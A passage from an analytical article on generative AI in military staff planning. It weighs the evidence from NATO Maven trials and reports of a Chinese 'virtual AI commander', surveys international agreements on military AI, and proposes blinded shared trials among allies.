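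The advice sounds sensible, but the report doesn't mention anyone comparing it with an experienced officer's choice. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force and organised the event, called it "incredible".

Captain Justin Cobb, a naval officer, had a model write a six-page warning order in 45 seconds. He estimated that it saved him two days on the formatting and language alone. The 45 seconds don't include the time he spent on what he called a "really detailed prompt", or the time needed to check the result. At three minutes a page, a careful reading would take 18 minutes. The saving would still be large if his estimate is right, but he had no second staff writing the same order by hand to compare against.

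Engineers also worked overnight during the event to build a new workflow that generated orders from other orders. "That didn't exist yesterday," David said. Changing software during a trial is a good way to discover what it can do but a poor way to measure its performance, because the tool being tested changes over the week.

David's team is now connecting NATO's Maven to the systems of members that have the same platform, including the United States, Britain, Poland and Sweden. This will make it easier for allies to share a picture of the battlefield, but five headquarters using the same tool, model and database could all make the same mistake, such as overlooking a ford.

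### What outsiders know about China

There is much less public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, reports that the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University has a "virtual AI commander" that plays a senior Chinese commander in simulated exercises. Officers can submit their plans to it and ask for a decision or for confirmation.

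If the description is accurate, the Chinese college has gone further than the American one. At Fort Leavenworth, a model umpired the game and later played the higher headquarters, whereas the Chinese system approves or rejects officers' plans. Students could get quick answers from it at any hour, but they could also learn to write whatever plan it tends to approve.

The claim has been retold several times, however. MP-IDSA took it from an article by another Indian think tank, and gives no number of exercises, no scores and no comparison with human commanders. MP-IDSA also makes an error about Hermes, Scale AI's planning model, which it describes correctly in one place but calls a planning exercise in another. Readers can correct that error from the public American account, but have no easy way to check the Chinese one.

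MP-IDSA's other examples show different things:

| Public evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A 2024 patent application for training a language model on intelligence data | Someone in Chinese military research had the idea | Whether anyone built it |
| A paper on ChatBIT, a military tool based on Meta's Llama model, by six researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science | Researchers built a prototype | Whether any headquarters uses it |
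| Reports of DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and soldiers' training | The PLA may be starting with low-risk uses | Whether planning staffs come next |

None of these shows that a trial has changed Chinese doctrine or the way staffs plan, though the PLA may have changed both in secret. Researchers may also exaggerate what a prototype can do to win funding, and foreign analysts who want bigger budgets at home have a reason to believe them. MP-IDSA's newest sources date from September 2025, so its account doesn't cover more than a year of fast progress since then.

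This matters outside China too, because Britain's defence leaders told their staff to adopt AI "faster than our adversaries", and Hegseth also assumes a race when he argues for speed. Intelligence agencies may know how quickly the PLA is moving, but the public can't judge it from patents and a third-hand account of a simulator.

### International agreements

Four sets of international talks deal with military AI:

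| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who has joined | Does it reach planning tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | No | More than 50 states by late 2024, including the United States and Britain but not China or Russia | Yes, in general terms |
| REAIM summits (2023, 2024 and 2026) | No | About 60 states backed each of the first two texts, and 35 of the 85 attending backed the third | Yes, in general terms |
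| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain (December 2024) | No | 159 states voted for it, Russia and North Korea against | Yes, in general terms |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Undecided | States in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons | Probably not |

The American-led political declaration has the most useful content for planning staffs. States that endorse it agree that they should test military AI rigorously throughout its life, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and train people to resist automation bias. The last commitment addresses problems like that of the War College player who defended a plan because the machine had said it was okay. But each state decides what counts as rigorous testing, and nobody inspects the results.

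The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), South Korea the second and Spain the third. Support from the big powers has weakened. The United States and China both backed the modest call to action in 2023, but China withheld its support in 2024 and neither country signed the 2026 outcome document. The summits still let smaller states, which have no AI planning tools of their own, question those that do.

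The General Assembly can only make recommendations to states. Its resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, and a follow-up in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The vote showed very wide agreement, but the text required almost nothing of the states that supported it.

The Geneva talks could produce firmer rules on autonomous weapons, which governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing. Many states want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one, and either could block a strong text because the talks work by consensus. Drone Wars UK wrote before the November meeting that states with large militaries had already weakened the draft.

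Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't cover planning tools, since a tool that lists buildings for a commander to approve doesn't attack anything itself. Older binding rules already apply to planners, such as the duty to verify targets in Additional Protocol I, which Britain has joined.

### Which arrangements would expose a weak trial

A British staff college might repeat the American trial, which compared two officers using AI agents with fourteen working without them, and report the same saving of more than 90% of the working hours. If the ministry then wanted to buy the agents, JSP 936 should expose the weakness of that evidence, because a separate team would have to verify the tool on separate data and somebody would have to explain how a classroom differs from a headquarters at war. These checks work only if the approvers ask for the evidence, and the approvers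 could be inside the organisation that wants the tool.

The directive has a bigger gap, because it governs AI systems but not findings about them. An instructor could put "AI saves 90% of planning time" on a slide, or a doctrine writer could repeat it in a manual, without needing a risk rating, because neither is fielding software.

One of the 32 allies could catch that claim when NATO ratifies the doctrine by asking how the college had measured it. By then, staffs throughout Allied Command Operations might have planned with Maven for years, and the manual would describe what they already did. In China, an internal reviewer may well catch weak trials, but nobody outside could tell whether that had happened. The declaration, the summits and the General Assembly's resolution wouldn't expose the trial, because they state principles and give no one the right to see a result.

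The allies could remedy this cheaply with a shared trial. In its June letter, Britain promises to look for "priority areas for shared trials" with its allies, and several of them now use the same platform. Six national staffs could plan the defence of the same river, three with Maven's assistants and three without. The two groups would then switch methods and plan the defence of a second river. Officers from a country not taking part would score the plans without knowing which staff wrote them or whether it used the assistants. Agreeing to the trial may be harder than agreeing on the software, because each army would have to let its allies see how well its staff plans by hand.
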